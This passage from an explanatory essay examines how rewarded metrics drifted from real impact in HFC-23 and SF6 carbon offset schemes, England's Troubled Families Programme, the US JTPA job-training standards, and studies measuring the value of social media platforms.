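The repair bonus was based on the assumption that every fault would have happened anyway, and the credit rules on the assumption that a plant would have made and vented all of its waste gas up to the cap. In both cases, the people being paid could affect whether the assumption was true.

Plants may have started making more of the waste gas before crediting began. Munnings, Leard and Bento (2016), in *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects*, note that the programme became public in 2003, but the baselines used data up to the end of 2004. A plant could therefore raise its output in the last year or so to earn more credits later. The review panel found that 14 of the 19 plants had their highest output in the final baseline year. This is weak evidence of manipulation, because demand was growing quickly and some plants had recently switched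 from making older refrigerants.

The rules used the lowest past ratio, which makes it harder for a plant to inflate its baseline in advance. But once the baseline is set, a plant that has found a way to run at 1.1% has no reason to reveal it. An old plant could also stay open for the credits when it would otherwise have closed, and the rules would still treat its past output as what it would have produced without the scheme.

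The panel also found that nothing prevented an operator from measuring the HFC-23 concentration several times and choosing the most favourable result.

### Russia removed the caps

Joint Implementation was a similar scheme for countries with their own Kyoto targets. Two Russian sites, each making both HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), earned credits for destroying waste. SF₆ is used in electrical equipment, and the treaty counted it as 23,900 times as powerful as carbon dioxide.

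Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015) report in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* that two of the three projects at these sites followed the capped rules in 2008 and 2009. In June 2011 the two projects dropped the caps and backdated the change to January 2010. From the second quarter of 2011, their waste rose abruptly to levels the plants had never reached before. The third project never had caps, and its reported waste also rose far above past levels. Most of the increase came from higher waste ratios, and little came from higher production. The paper cites an estimate of 28 to 33 million excess credits, or 66% to 79% of the credits issued for periods without caps.

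The caps had clearly been limiting the damage. At Changshu Haike, which had a cap, the comparable share was about a third.

The largest reported change in the ratio of waste gas to useful output was at HaloPolymer Perm. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* gives the plant's SF₆ waste as 2% of useful output before it could earn credits and 16.9% between 2008 and 2010. But the project was not approved until 2011 or 2012, and it then claimed credits back to 2008. The ratio alone can't show whether the plant made more waste in advance because it expected the credits, or later reported more waste than it had made.

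Russia's national emissions inventory is a held-out measure here, because no plant earned credits from it. It listed SF₆ emissions of 28 to 53 tonnes a year from 2000 to 2007. The projects claimed to be cutting 93 to 199 tonnes a year, more than the country had reported emitting. Some project reports showed more HFC-23 burned than generated, and the auditor approved them.

### Whether under-crediting made up for it

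Munnings and colleagues argue that critics counted over-crediting but left out under-crediting. The caps stayed fixed while the industry grew, so a plant might destroy more HFC-23 than it received credits for. They compared the credits of 12 plants in China and Mexico between 2006 and 2013 with three projections of what the plants would have emitted without the scheme. In the middle projection, 5,926 tonnes of HFC-23 were over-credited and 5,941 tonnes of cuts were under-credited, so the two almost cancelled out. They conclude that the projects probably had little net effect on emissions.

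Over-crediting minus under-crediting equals the amount credited minus the amount the plants would have released anyway. The results below, in tonnes of HFC-23, use the caps the plants actually had.

| Projection | Credited | Released without the scheme | Net over-crediting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 41,527 | 33,550 | 7,977 |
| Middle | 41,527 | 41,542 | −15 |
| High | 41,527 | 75,526 | −33,999 |

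The amount credited is the same under each projection, so the result depends entirely on the projection used. The low projection assumes that plants would have installed incinerators without being paid, although Munnings and colleagues know of no plant in a developing country that did so outside the scheme. The high projection applies the whole industry's growth rate to plants that already existed, even though much of that growth came from new plants. The middle projection uses an expert's suggestion that a plant's HFC-23 emissions might grow by 25% over five years, after which Munnings and colleagues held them flat.

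If the middle projection is 10% too high, the net result changes from zero to about 4,100 tonnes of over-crediting, or 48 million credits. An error of that size is plausible, because the average ratio at these plants fell 12%, from 3.2% in 2002 to 2.83% in 2012, even though the credits discouraged reductions. Without the credits it might have fallen further. Munnings and colleagues also assumed that two plants that had cut production sharply at their limits would otherwise have emitted nothing, and the middle projection then gave 2,736 tonnes of over-crediting.

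Still, they are right that under-crediting happened. They cite an analysis of monitoring reports which found that plants destroyed about 20% more HFC-23 than they received credits for. Scientists also later raised their estimate of the gas's warming effect from 11,700 to 14,800 times that of carbon dioxide. On the newer figure, the credits cause no net warming if at least 79% of the credited tonnes are real. The low projection is just above that threshold, with total cuts equal to 81% of the credited amount. Changshu Haike would fall short at its cap, with 67%, and the uncapped Russian projects would fall far short.

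So the Chinese and Mexican plants could have kept their ratios high to earn more money while the projects as a whole did little net harm. The near-perfect balance in the middle projection is much less certain than it looks.

### How the rules changed

The CDM Executive Board's *Draft revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001*, from 2011, proposed lowering the cap on the ratio to 1%, or to the lowest ratio a production line had ever achieved if that was lower. Under the draft, a plant could use 1.2% if it also burned enough waste from production lines that earned no credits. The draft also based eligible production on the average of past years rather than the maximum. Version 6 of the rules included the 1% figure.

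Under the new cap, the invented plant would earn 1,170,000 credits whether its ratio was 1.5% or 3%, so it would gain nothing by making extra waste. But it would still earn 117 credits, or about $820, for each extra tonne of eligible HCFC-22. For this reason, Carbon Market Watch had asked for a cap of 0.2%, which would have cut the payment to about $160. The lower cap would have deliberately given plants fewer credits than they deserved, but most had already paid for their incinerators and could run them cheaply.

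Existing projects kept their old rules until their seven- or ten-year crediting periods ended, but buyers acted sooner. From December 2012, New Zealand barred companies in its carbon market from using these credits, and the European Union did the same after April 2013.

The bans stopped the bad credits but also removed the main reason to keep burning the gas. Munnings and colleagues cite an estimate that the plants could emit the equivalent of 112 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they stopped burning it, and suggest paying for incinerators directly. An incinerator costs about $13.6 million to install and $35,000 a year to run, so the invented plant's credits at a 1.5% ratio would cover most of the cost in one year. Paying for equipment also gives a plant no reason to make more waste.

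Calel, an economist commenting on Schneider's paper, argues that the perverse incentives came from a deeper institutional failure and that a better baseline wouldn't be enough to fix them. The Russian case supports this, since the projects there had workable caps but were allowed to remove them.

### Over-crediting beyond waste gases

Kollmuss and colleagues examined Joint Implementation as a whole and judged that about three-quarters of its credits were unlikely to represent additional cuts. They estimated that the scheme may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes.

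To protect against this, the scheme required a country to cancel one of its own emission allowances for every credit it issued, so a country that issued bad credits would have to make further cuts itself. But Russia and Ukraine had far more allowances than they needed, because their industries had shrunk after the Soviet Union collapsed, so they could cancel some without making further cuts. About 95% of the scheme's credits came from countries with large surpluses. Yeo (2015) reports in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* that countries issued 97% of the credits without international oversight. Results still varied widely, and Kollmuss and colleagues rated 97% of Germany's credits as sound.

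National inventories also helped expose problems outside the chemical industry. Ukrainian projects to fix leaking gas pipes claimed to save 14.3 million tonnes a year, while the country reported emissions of 10.5 million tonnes a year from gas distribution. If both figures were right, emissions would have been more than twice as high without the projects. This check takes little work, but it is useful only when the claimed cut is large compared with the sector's emissions. Other Ukrainian projects, which extended the gas network, claimed to save 2.9 million tonnes a year across sectors so large that the claim could not be checked against the inventory.

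## Paying for results in social programmes: what comparison groups showed

The carbon credit rules were based on an assumption about how much plants would emit without the scheme, and the plants could influence whether that assumption held. When the British government began paying English councils to help families in difficulty, it similarly assumed that existing services would have solved the problems of one family in six anyway. Researchers found that similar families outside the programme had improved about as much as those inside it.

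David Cameron, then prime minister, set out plans for the Troubled Families Programme after riots in 2011. The programme ran from 2012 to 2015 with a budget of £448 million and a target of 117,910 families, which ministers usually rounded to 120,000. A family qualified if it had a member involved in crime or anti-social behaviour, a child missing school and an adult claiming out-of-work benefits. Councils could also admit a family that met two of these conditions and cost public services a lot. They usually gave each family a keyworker, who dealt with the whole household and coordinated its services.

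### How a council claimed a family

*The Troubled Families Programme (England)* (Bate and Bellis, 2019), a briefing for members of Parliament, describes two ways a council could count a family as "turned around".

- School and crime: each child had fewer than three temporary exclusions and less than 15% unauthorised absence over the last three terms, anti-social behaviour across the family had fallen by 60% in the last six months, and offending by under-18s had fallen by at least 33% in the last six months. Only the parts relevant to the family applied.
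- Work: at least one adult had moved off out-of-work benefits and into continuous employment in the last six months.

A successful claim was worth up to £4,000, about 40% of the estimated cost of intensive help. In the first year, 80% of the payment was an upfront fee and 20% depended on results. By the third year, 40% was upfront and 60% depended on results. Because of the one-in-six assumption, the government paid for only five out of every six families.

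By May 2015, councils had claimed payment for 116,654 families, or 99% of the target. Of these, 104,733 qualified through results on school and crime and 11,921 through work. The success rate was 100% in 132 of the 152 councils.

The 99% is a share of the target, not of the families that councils worked with. The government set each council a target number of families, based on its population and deprivation, and would not pay for more. Louise Casey, who ran the programme, told MPs that councils had worked with extra families to reach their targets, though she didn't think it was "masses more". A council with a target of 100 could work with 150 families, succeed with two-thirds of them and report 100%. Manchester had a target of 2,385 families and claimed exactly that number. Jonathan Portes, an economist at the National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR), mocked the published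 figures as implausible.

The rule was also fairly easy to meet. A child whose unauthorised absence fell from 16% to 14% passed the attendance condition. *More than 105,000 troubled families turned around* (2015), a government press release, described children who met this condition as "back in school for a year". A family could qualify while its adults were still out of work, and the rule did not cover debt, domestic violence or mental health. Critics complained that some councils searched their records for families who already met the rule and claimed payment for them after giving them little or no help. Nobody seems to have established how common this was. Councils declared their own results, and the government made spot checks.

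Even on the government's own assumption, existing services would have turned around about 19,700 of the 117,910 families, so the programme can be credited with roughly 97,000 rather than 116,654.

### Why families can improve without help

People who join a programme when things are unusually bad will, on average, be doing better later, even if the programme doesn't help them. This is called regression to the mean.

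Suppose each of 1,000 families has an even chance, in any six months, of a bad spell with six incidents of anti-social behaviour or a quiet spell with two. A council enrols the 500 families in a bad spell, does nothing for them, and checks every six months whether incidents have fallen by 60%. A drop from six to two is 67%, so any family in a quiet spell passes.

| Six-month period | Families in a bad spell | Average incidents | Families that have passed at least once |
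|---|---|---|---|
| When they join | 500 | 6 | 0 |
| First after joining | 250 | 4 | 250 |
| Second | 250 | 4 | 375 |
| Third | 250 | 4 | 438 |
| Fourth | 250 | 4 | 469 |

Average incidents fall by a third in the first six months because the council picked families when they were having a bad spell. The number of passes then keeps growing, even though nothing else improves, because a family needs only one quiet spell to pass and the council can wait for it. After two years the council can claim payment for 94% of its families, though half of them are having a bad spell then.

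Real problems last longer than this, but even if each family has only a one-in-four chance of a quiet spell, 68% pass at least once within two years. A council with 150 such families would have about 103 passes and still reach a target of 100. The actual rule was harder to meet in one respect, because a family on the school and crime route had to meet all the relevant conditions together. So the example doesn't show how many families would have qualified without help, but it does show that a very high success rate is possible even when a programme has no effect.

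If the council had chosen 250 of the 500 families by lottery and left them out of the programme, those families would have improved about as much as the other 250.

### The £1.2 billion saving

The press release also included an estimate that the programme had saved taxpayers £1.2 billion. This was based on data from seven council areas, where the average saving per family was £12,000 and the average cost of help was £5,493. The £1.2 billion was the saving before subtracting the cost of the help.

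The savings estimate also lacked a baseline. Full Fact's *£1.2 billion saved?* (2015) points out that the fall in spending on the families after they got help doesn't show that the help caused it. Savings also varied widely among the seven areas. Most saved between £6,000 and £10,000 per family, while Staffordshire saved £49,000, so the average may not have applied to the other 145 councils.

A small natural improvement would remove the saving. *Troubled Families programme delivers substantial savings* (Lepper, 2015) gives slightly different averages from the same government analysis: a benefit of £11,200 per family, a cost of £5,214, and public spending of £26,000 on each family in the year before it joined. The net benefit is £5,986, or 23% of the earlier spending. The programme saved nothing if spending on these families would have fallen by 23% anyway as their crises passed.

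The government later collected figures from 67 councils and estimated a gross benefit of about £7,050 per family per year. This time it acknowledged that the fall might reflect national trends or problems easing on their own. In October 2016 the department's most senior official told MPs that it was not claiming any definite savings.

### What happened to similar families outside the programme

The government had commissioned an independent evaluation, which came out in October 2016. In *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*, Bewley, George and colleagues (2016) linked data from 56 councils, covering about a quarter of the families in the programme, to national records of benefits, employment, schooling, child welfare and offending. Councils did not claim payments from those records, so the records were close to a held-out measure, although they covered many of the same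 problems as the payment rule.

The comparison group consisted mainly of families that met at least two of the three national conditions but had not joined. Bewley and colleagues used propensity score matching: they estimated each family's chance of joining from its recorded characteristics and history, then compared participants with non-participants who had had a similar chance. This makes the groups alike in what the records contain, but it can't remove unrecorded differences.

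Bewley and colleagues found no significant effect on whether adults were working or claiming out-of-work benefits 12 or 18 months after joining the programme. Some estimates for school absence, children in care and offending were statistically significant, but some were positive and others negative, and they changed with the method. The researchers had tested several hundred hypotheses, and about one in twenty would look significant by chance. Families who received more intensive help did no better. A second analysis, which compared families who joined early with those who had not yet started, did not change the conclusion.

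NIESR's *The trouble with the Troubled Families Programme* explains that this doesn't contradict the 99%, because councils counted good outcomes without subtracting those that would have happened anyway. Both groups of families improved by similar amounts. The comparison families could still use ordinary council services, so the result shows what the programme added to those services, not whether help of any kind works.

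### How far to trust the null result

The data had serious gaps. Only 39% of the councils that answered a questionnaire had supplied information on every family they worked with. Some families' status was unclear, so the researchers had to decide which group to put them in. They also assumed that anyone missing from the employment records had no job.

Bewley and colleagues argue that these problems would not bias the results if they affected both groups equally. But random mistakes about which families took part would still make a real effect look smaller. If a tenth of each group belonged in the other, a true benefit of 5 percentage points would appear as 4. Such mistakes could hide a small effect, but they would hardly make a 99% success rate look like no effect.

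Unrecorded differences between participants and comparison families could have biased the results in either direction. Nearly a third of the councils that answered the questionnaire helped the families with the greatest needs first. If the records missed part of that need, participants started out worse off than their matches, and the study would understate the programme's benefit. However, comparison families had no joining date, so the researchers gave them random ones. Participants were more likely to be in crisis at their start date, so some of their natural recovery could have looked like an effect of the programme. Matching on past offending and benefit claims would have reduced this bias but may not have removed it.

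Timing is another possible explanation, because some families were still getting help after 12 months. NIESR replies that the data should have shown some improvement by then, particularly in employment, where successful programmes usually have an early effect. The average could also hide differences between councils, with some helping families and others harming them.

Portes was one of the study's four authors, and he had publicly ridiculed the official figures before the study came out. But a different team reached a similar conclusion using a survey. *Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme* (Purdon and Bryson, 2016) compared 495 families who had joined about nine months earlier with 314 who were about to join or had just joined. After matching, the first group did no better on nearly all measures of work, schooling, crime, health and housing, though they were more likely to say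 they were managing well financially.

The programme families were also more likely to say that they were in control of their lives, that their worst problems were behind them and that they were positive about the future. Purdon and Bryson suggest that this could be an early sign of later improvements, since about 70% of these families were still in the programme when interviewed. It could also be regression to the mean. The comparison families were just joining, when things were probably at their worst, and the survey did not measure how the programme families had felt when they joined. The same bias would make the programme look better on every other measure too, yet most of them showed no difference.

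### A later phase with some measurable benefits

The government expanded the programme in 2015, with £920 million to reach up to 400,000 more families by 2020. It changed the standard for success from "turned around" to "significant and sustained progress", and paid councils £1,000 for each family they worked with and another £800 for each success.

The new evaluation followed families for longer. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's *National evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme 2015-2020* (2019) reports these differences from a matched comparison group:

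| Outcome | Comparison group | Programme group |
|---|---|---|
| Children in care, 19 to 24 months after joining | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| Adults given custodial sentences within 24 months | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Under-18s given custodial sentences within 24 months | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Under-18s convicted within 24 months | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Adults claiming Jobseeker's Allowance, 19 to 24 months after joining | 10.5% | 9.3% |

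The programme and comparison groups did not differ significantly in adult convictions, claims for the main sickness benefit or the share of children whom councils classed as in need, and there was no clear evidence of an effect on employment. More children in the programme group were on child protection plans between 7 and 18 months after joining. The ministry suggests that keyworkers were finding previously unnoticed problems, which is plausible but untested.

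The most important result is the fall in care, by 8 children in every 1,000. Care is so expensive that even small reductions are worth a lot. The ministry estimated that each £1 spent brought £2.28 of benefits to society, or £1.94 without the effect on Jobseeker's Allowance. The first evaluation could easily have missed an effect like this, because it followed child welfare for only 12 months.

The second evaluation also depended on matching. The Behavioural Insights Team, a policy research organisation, notes that the programme had no built-in randomised trial or staggered start. Councils couldn't begin with 400,000 families at once, so assigning start dates by lottery would have provided a much better comparison group without reducing the number helped.

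The government continued to count successes. According to the Department for Education's *Supporting Families Whole Family Working Informing Future System Reform*, the programme, by then renamed Supporting Families, ended in March 2025 with a total of 858,179 successful family outcomes since 2012. That total does not separate the phase in which researchers found no consistent effect from the one in which they found some benefits.

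### Whether a programme works, and whether its metric ranks people by impact

Bewley and colleagues could not compare results between councils, so nobody knows whether the councils that claimed the most families did the most good. The metric could hardly have ranked them anyway, because 132 of them were at 100%. Whether the programme worked is a separate question, since a programme can help people even if its metric directs money to the places where it helps least.

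Researchers could test this directly in a job-training programme in the United States. Under the Job Training Partnership Act (JTPA), which began in 1982, more than 600 local centres offered disadvantaged people classroom training, subsidised jobs and help with looking for work. States judged the centres by how many trainees had jobs, and at what wages, when they left the programme or 13 weeks later. A centre that did well could add as much as 20 to 30% to its regular budget. States could adjust the targets for local economic conditions and the kinds of people a centre served, but they didn't estimate what the trainees would have earned without training, because that takes years and managers wanted feedback quickly.

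Here is an invented example of how such a metric can mislead.

| Group | In work without training | In work after training | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recently employed | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| Long-term unemployed | 30% | 50% | 20 points |

Training helps both the recently employed and the long-term unemployed. But if a centre gives 100 places to the recently employed instead of the long-term unemployed, it can report 35 more people in work, while the number who have work because of the training falls by 15. Choosing clients who will score well over those who will gain the most is called cream skimming.

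Write Y₁ and Y₀ for a person's outcomes with and without training, and Δ for the impact, Y₁ − Y₀. Then

Cov(Y₁, Δ) = Cov(Y₀, Δ) + Var(Δ)

The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and the variance, Var, measures how much the impact differs between people. Variance is never negative, so the metric tends to fall as impact rises only if people who would do well anyway tend to gain less, by enough to outweigh the variance. This happens in the example, where the groups are of equal size, because the covariance term is −187.5 and the variance is 56.25.

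If training helped everybody equally, both terms would be zero. The metric would then be useless for finding the people who gain most, but cream skimming would not reduce the total benefit. It would still take places from people who needed them more, though the law directed centres to serve those "most in need" as well as those who could benefit.

### Testing the metric against a randomised experiment

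Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2002), in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, used an experiment at 16 JTPA centres. After a centre accepted an applicant, a lottery determined whether that person could use its services or had to wait 18 months. This gave the researchers a far better baseline than the English evaluators had. They concluded that the short-term measures were weakly, and sometimes perversely, related to long-term impact.

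An experiment gives the average impact for a group, not for a person, so they divided the adults into 43 subgroups by characteristics such as age, education, recent work and training centre. For each subgroup they calculated two numbers:

1. the impact, which was the average outcome of people offered training minus that of the control group, scaled up because around 40% of those offered training never enrolled;
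2. the average score on a performance measure, such as the hourly wage on leaving the programme.

Researchers then checked whether the programme had larger impacts on subgroups with higher scores. *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011) gives the full results of 32 comparisons, covering four performance measures and four outcomes separately for men and women. The performance measure never explained more than about 12% of the variation in impact, and usually explained less than 3%. The relationship was negative in 15 of the 16 comparisons for women and 5 of the 16 for men. Among women, for example, a subgroup that left the programme with wages $1 an hour higher had an earnings gain about $578 smaller over 18 months.

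There is good evidence that these measures were a poor substitute for an experiment, but the negative results are only weak evidence that they systematically favoured the wrong people. Only one of the 32 relationships was statistically significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce. Each person with complete data belonged to eight of the 43 subgroups, so the comparisons contain less information than 43 separate groups would. The impact estimates were also noisy, which lowers the share of variation that even a good metric can explain.

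The JTPA measures did badly even though shared error probably made them look better than they were. Luck in finding work would raise both a subgroup's score and its estimated impact, the same kind of error that Provenzano found in Zalando's experiments.

Employment and earnings 13 weeks after people left a programme usually predicted its impact less well than outcomes on the day they left. Training may lead people to take further courses, which lowers their earnings at first but raises them later, so a successful trainee can look like a failure after three months.

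Heckman and colleagues list six other studies that made similar comparisons. Four reached much the same conclusion and two had mixed results. The most favourable study looked at a scheme that trained welfare recipients for one occupation, home health aide. The scheme's clients and training were fairly uniform, so the results may not apply to a programme as varied as JTPA.

### Whether choosing the best clients did harm

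The JTPA data include cases where cream skimming would have hurt and others where it would have helped. Women on welfare tended to have worse outcomes, but their earnings rose by an estimated $3,624 over 30 months, while other women lost $947. Selecting for high scores would have steered centres away from the women who gained most. Among men, those who already had a job when they applied gained $2,839 over 18 months, while those outside the labour force lost $2,194, so selecting for high scores would have raised the total benefit. Most other differences between subgroups were too uncertain to interpret.

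Heckman and colleagues also compared people at the same rank in the two earnings distributions, such as the median trainee and the median member of the control group. This assumes that training doesn't change anybody's rank, which an experiment can't confirm. For women, the estimated gain was zero in the bottom fifth, because those women earned nothing with or without training, and roughly constant from there up to the 90th percentile, at about $800 over 18 months. On that evidence, choosing among the top four-fifths made little difference to the total benefit, while concentrating on the bottom fifth would have reduced it.

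The study concludes that the losses or gains from cream skimming were probably small. Caseworkers rarely learned how trainees did in the long run and could not predict who would benefit, so even a centre that wanted to choose the clients it could help most would have struggled. But the experiment covered only people whom centres had already accepted. At one site only about a third of applicants were accepted, and the pattern may have been different among the rest. The experiment also couldn't show whether the awards made staff work harder and so raised every trainee's gains.

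### Choosing when to count a trainee

Centres could also improve their scores without changing whom they trained. A trainee's result counted when the centre formally recorded that the person had left, and centres had some control over that date.

A training centre can improve its figures, without helping anyone find a job, by changing when it records trainees as having left. Suppose it gets an award if 60% of the trainees who leave in a year have jobs. If 58 of its 100 leavers have jobs, it misses the award. If it keeps four of the unemployed trainees on its books until next year, the rate becomes 58 out of 96, or 60.4%, and it gets the award. In a good year it can do the opposite. If 65 of its 100 leavers have jobs, it can close the files of eight more unemployed trainees and still get the award, at 65 out of 108, while keeping those eight out of next year's figures.

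In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Courty and Marschke (2004) found that this kind of strategic reporting had a negative effect on the programme's true goal. Smith, who also worked on the Heckman studies, reviewed research on the JTPA standards and concluded that they did little to increase the programme's effect on employment and earnings, and that they encouraged gaming.

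Centres were already competing for awards when the experiment took place, so its results can't show whether the metric was poor from the start or the awards made it worse. A before-and-after comparison can separate the two, and Courty and Marschke made one in *A General Test of Gaming*, using data from a public organisation. If people game a measure, its correlation with the true goal should weaken once it starts to earn rewards, and their results were consistent with this.

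## Social media: each user's choice can add up to a loss for all

The job-training experiment could compare trainees with people on a waiting list because training one person probably changed little for the others. Social media users affect one another much more. What someone loses by leaving a platform depends on who stays, so the platform's measured benefit depends on whether one person leaves or everyone does.

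Most social media is free, so economists can't judge its value from what people pay. Instead they ask users how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a while. Each answer estimates that user's consumer surplus, the benefit someone gets from a product beyond its price. Adding up the answers gives a total payoff measure for the platform.

The survey in *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) gives participants a list of cash offers. For each offer, they choose whether to take the money and deactivate Instagram for a month or refuse it and stay. The researchers may then pick one offer at random and carry out the participant's choice. This gives participants a reason to answer honestly, because asking for more can't raise the offer. Someone who would leave for $50 but holds out for $80 would miss out if the researchers picked a $60 offer.

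### How the total can be positive when everyone is worse off

Each answer assumes that everybody else stays. Suppose 100 students all use a platform that wastes their time, leaving each of them $5 a month worse off than if it didn't exist, even after counting everything they enjoy about it. A student who left alone would be $50 a month worse off than if the platform didn't exist, because the others arrange their social lives there. Each student would therefore need $45 a month to leave. The total is $4,500 a month, even though the platform makes the students $500 a month worse off as a group.

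Write u(1, X) for a person's benefit from using the platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) for their benefit from staying off it. If nobody uses it, the benefit is u(0, 0), which we can set to zero. The two measures for a user are

surplus from using it = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

surplus from its existence = u(1, X) − u(0, 0)

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, point out that most earlier work assumed that other people's use neither helps nor harms someone who abstains, so u(0, X) is zero and the measures agree. When u(0, X) is negative, the first measure is too high. It can be positive while the second is negative, a case they call a product market trap.

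A company could also raise the usual measure by making life worse for people who abstain. If a new feature increased the lone student's loss from $50 to $70, each student would need $65 to leave and the total would rise to $6,500, with nobody better off. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of the green bubbles that mark texts from other phones on an iPhone. The bubbles may increase iPhone sales by embarrassing people who don't have one.

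### What students would pay for everyone to leave

Bursztyn and colleagues measured both kinds of surplus among American college students in the summer of 2023. They asked platform users about three ways of deactivating for four weeks:

1. The student leaves and everyone else at their university stays.
2. The student leaves after the researchers have also offered the other participating students money to leave.
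3. All participating students leave together, including the one answering.

For the third question, students could ask for money or give some up to make it happen. Non-users answered only this question, in a version about whether the users should leave. The researchers narrowed most answers to a $20 range and used its midpoint.

The final samples were 371 users and 336 non-users for TikTok, and 235 users and 25 non-users for Instagram. Another 272 students answered about navigation apps such as Google Maps, which should do less harm to people who don't use them. The average values are in dollars, and a minus sign means people would pay to have the product gone.

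| | TikTok | Instagram | Maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, leaving alone | 55 | 47 | 49 |
| Users, when others are asked to leave too | 39 | 37 | 41 |
| Users, everyone leaving together | −24 | −6 | 17 |
| Non-users, all users leaving | −65 | −39 | no non-users |

Multiplying the unrounded averages by the number of people gives the totals for each sample.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Usual measure | $20,472 | $11,050 |
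| Value of its existence to users | −$8,871 | −$1,490 |
| Value of its existence to users and non-users | −$30,712 | −$2,460 |

The first two rows cover the same people over the same four weeks and differ only in the baseline. The usual measure counts every non-user as zero, so including non-users widens the gap.

The averages also show why students might find it hard to quit TikTok by agreement. If using it while others do is worth −$24 to a student, and quitting alone costs another $55, a student who quits alone ends up at −$79.

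| Average TikTok user | Others stay | Others leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | −$24 | $39 |
| Leaves | −$79 | $0 |

The average student does better by staying on the platform, whatever the others do, yet would prefer everyone leaving to everyone staying. In this prisoner's dilemma, an agreement to quit would be fragile because each student would gain by going back.

### How firm the change of sign is

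The drop between the two measures is large for both platforms, but the evidence for a negative total is much stronger for TikTok. The spread of answers implies a standard error of about $5 for TikTok users, so −$24 is clearly below zero. For Instagram users the standard error is about $7, so the 95% interval is roughly −$20 to $7. The median Instagram user put a small positive value on the platform's existence, and 46% put a negative value on its existence, compared with 60% of TikTok users.

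Another problem is that the collective offer was never carried out. The researchers told students that a mass deactivation would go ahead if the study recruited more than two-thirds of the students at a university. The recruitment company's panel included only about 7% of undergraduates at the colleges involved, and no university reached the threshold. Bursztyn and colleagues admit that their approach "may come close to the boundary of deception". The study's trial registry entry, Bursztyn (2025), describes the surveys as "hypothetical-valuation" and mentions a lottery only for individual deactivations.

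Students seem to have taken the offer fairly seriously. Those asked about Instagram put the chance of reaching the threshold at 45% on average. Students who thought it more likely were no less negative about the platform's existence, which suggests that the negative answers did not come from people who thought their answers wouldn't matter. However, these beliefs were not randomly assigned, so students who thought it more likely may have differed in other ways.

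The scales also differed, since only the collective question allowed large negative values. Bursztyn and colleagues checked whether this mattered by assuming that everyone who would quit on their own without being paid valued the platform at −$210. The average values for quitting on one's own were still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram.

The value of Maps stayed positive when students were asked about everyone giving it up, so the collective question doesn't automatically produce negative answers. But that value was $32 lower than the value for giving up Maps alone, perhaps because some students dislike big technology companies or other people's phone use. The drop for Instagram was $53. If $32 of the drop on each platform has nothing to do with harm to people who abstain, adding it back makes both collective values positive, at about $26 for Instagram and $8 for TikTok.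 That correction is probably too large, because a dislike of everyone being on their phones may reflect a real harm the platforms cause. Still, whether the values are positive or negative depends on how much of the correction we accept.

On a simpler question that didn't involve money, 33% of TikTok users, 57% of Instagram users and 5% of Maps users said they would prefer to live in a world without the product. This supports the idea that many people use platforms they wish didn't exist, but Instagram looks worse than TikTok on this question, while TikTok looks worse in the answers about money.

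Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused wanted a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. If those who refused valued Instagram's existence at more than about $5 on average, the average across all Instagram users would be positive. For TikTok, the threshold is about $32.

*Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by the same team, acknowledges that college students don't represent all users and that the amounts would probably differ for other groups. The surveys also took place during the summer break, when students can't easily meet in person and may value the platforms more than usual.

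### Paying people to leave Facebook or Instagram

In two large randomised experiments before the 2020 US election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to deactivate their Facebook or Instagram accounts and then asked how they felt (*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, 2025). One group stayed off the platform for six weeks, while the control group stayed off for only the first week.

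Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041. Both effects are small. If scores follow a normal distribution, the Facebook effect would move the median person to about the 52nd percentile. Exploratory analysis suggested that the Facebook effect came mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram effect from women under 25.

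People demand money to leave the platform even though leaving makes them feel slightly better, perhaps because they care about things the index leaves out, such as keeping up with friends, or because they misjudge how leaving will feel. Neither the payment nor the change in mood shows what life would be like if the platform did not exist.

A deactivation experiment compares people who leave a platform with people who stay, while nearly everyone they know is still on it. Any effect that other people's use has on both groups cancels out. Suppose a platform lowers everybody's well-being by 5 points, including that of people who don't use it, and lowers its users' well-being by 1 more. A perfect experiment would find that quitting raises a user's well-being by 1 point, while removing the platform would raise it by 6. If people who quit alone also lost 3 points through loneliness, the experiment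 would find that quitting lowers well-being by 2 points, though removing the platform would still raise it by 6. The error can go the other way if people who abstain benefit from news that their friends find online.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, calls these local and global interventions. Besides social exclusion, he lists three ways other people's use could affect someone who has quit: friends show them content, poor mental health spreads between people, and institutions adapt to a world where everyone is online. He concludes that small effects in existing experiments are little evidence against the claim that mass adoption harmed teenagers. He doesn't fully endorse that claim, and he thinks the experiments are still useful to someone deciding whether to quit.

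Felton also warns that quitting may not undo the effects of joining. A teenager who has learned to compare herself with influencers may keep doing it during three weeks offline. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found this kind of asymmetry in politics when they switched the algorithmic feed on X, formerly Twitter, on for some people and off for others (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*). According to Nature Asia (2026), people who got the algorithm adopted more conservative priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists, but switching it off changed little. Researchers who only switched it off could have concluded that the algorithm had no effect.

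A better test of a world without a platform would be a cluster-randomised trial, which assigns whole groups, such as schools, to leave the platform or keep it. The trial would capture changes within each school but not in the wider culture, which would still be online.

### What Twitter's ranking chose and what users said they wanted

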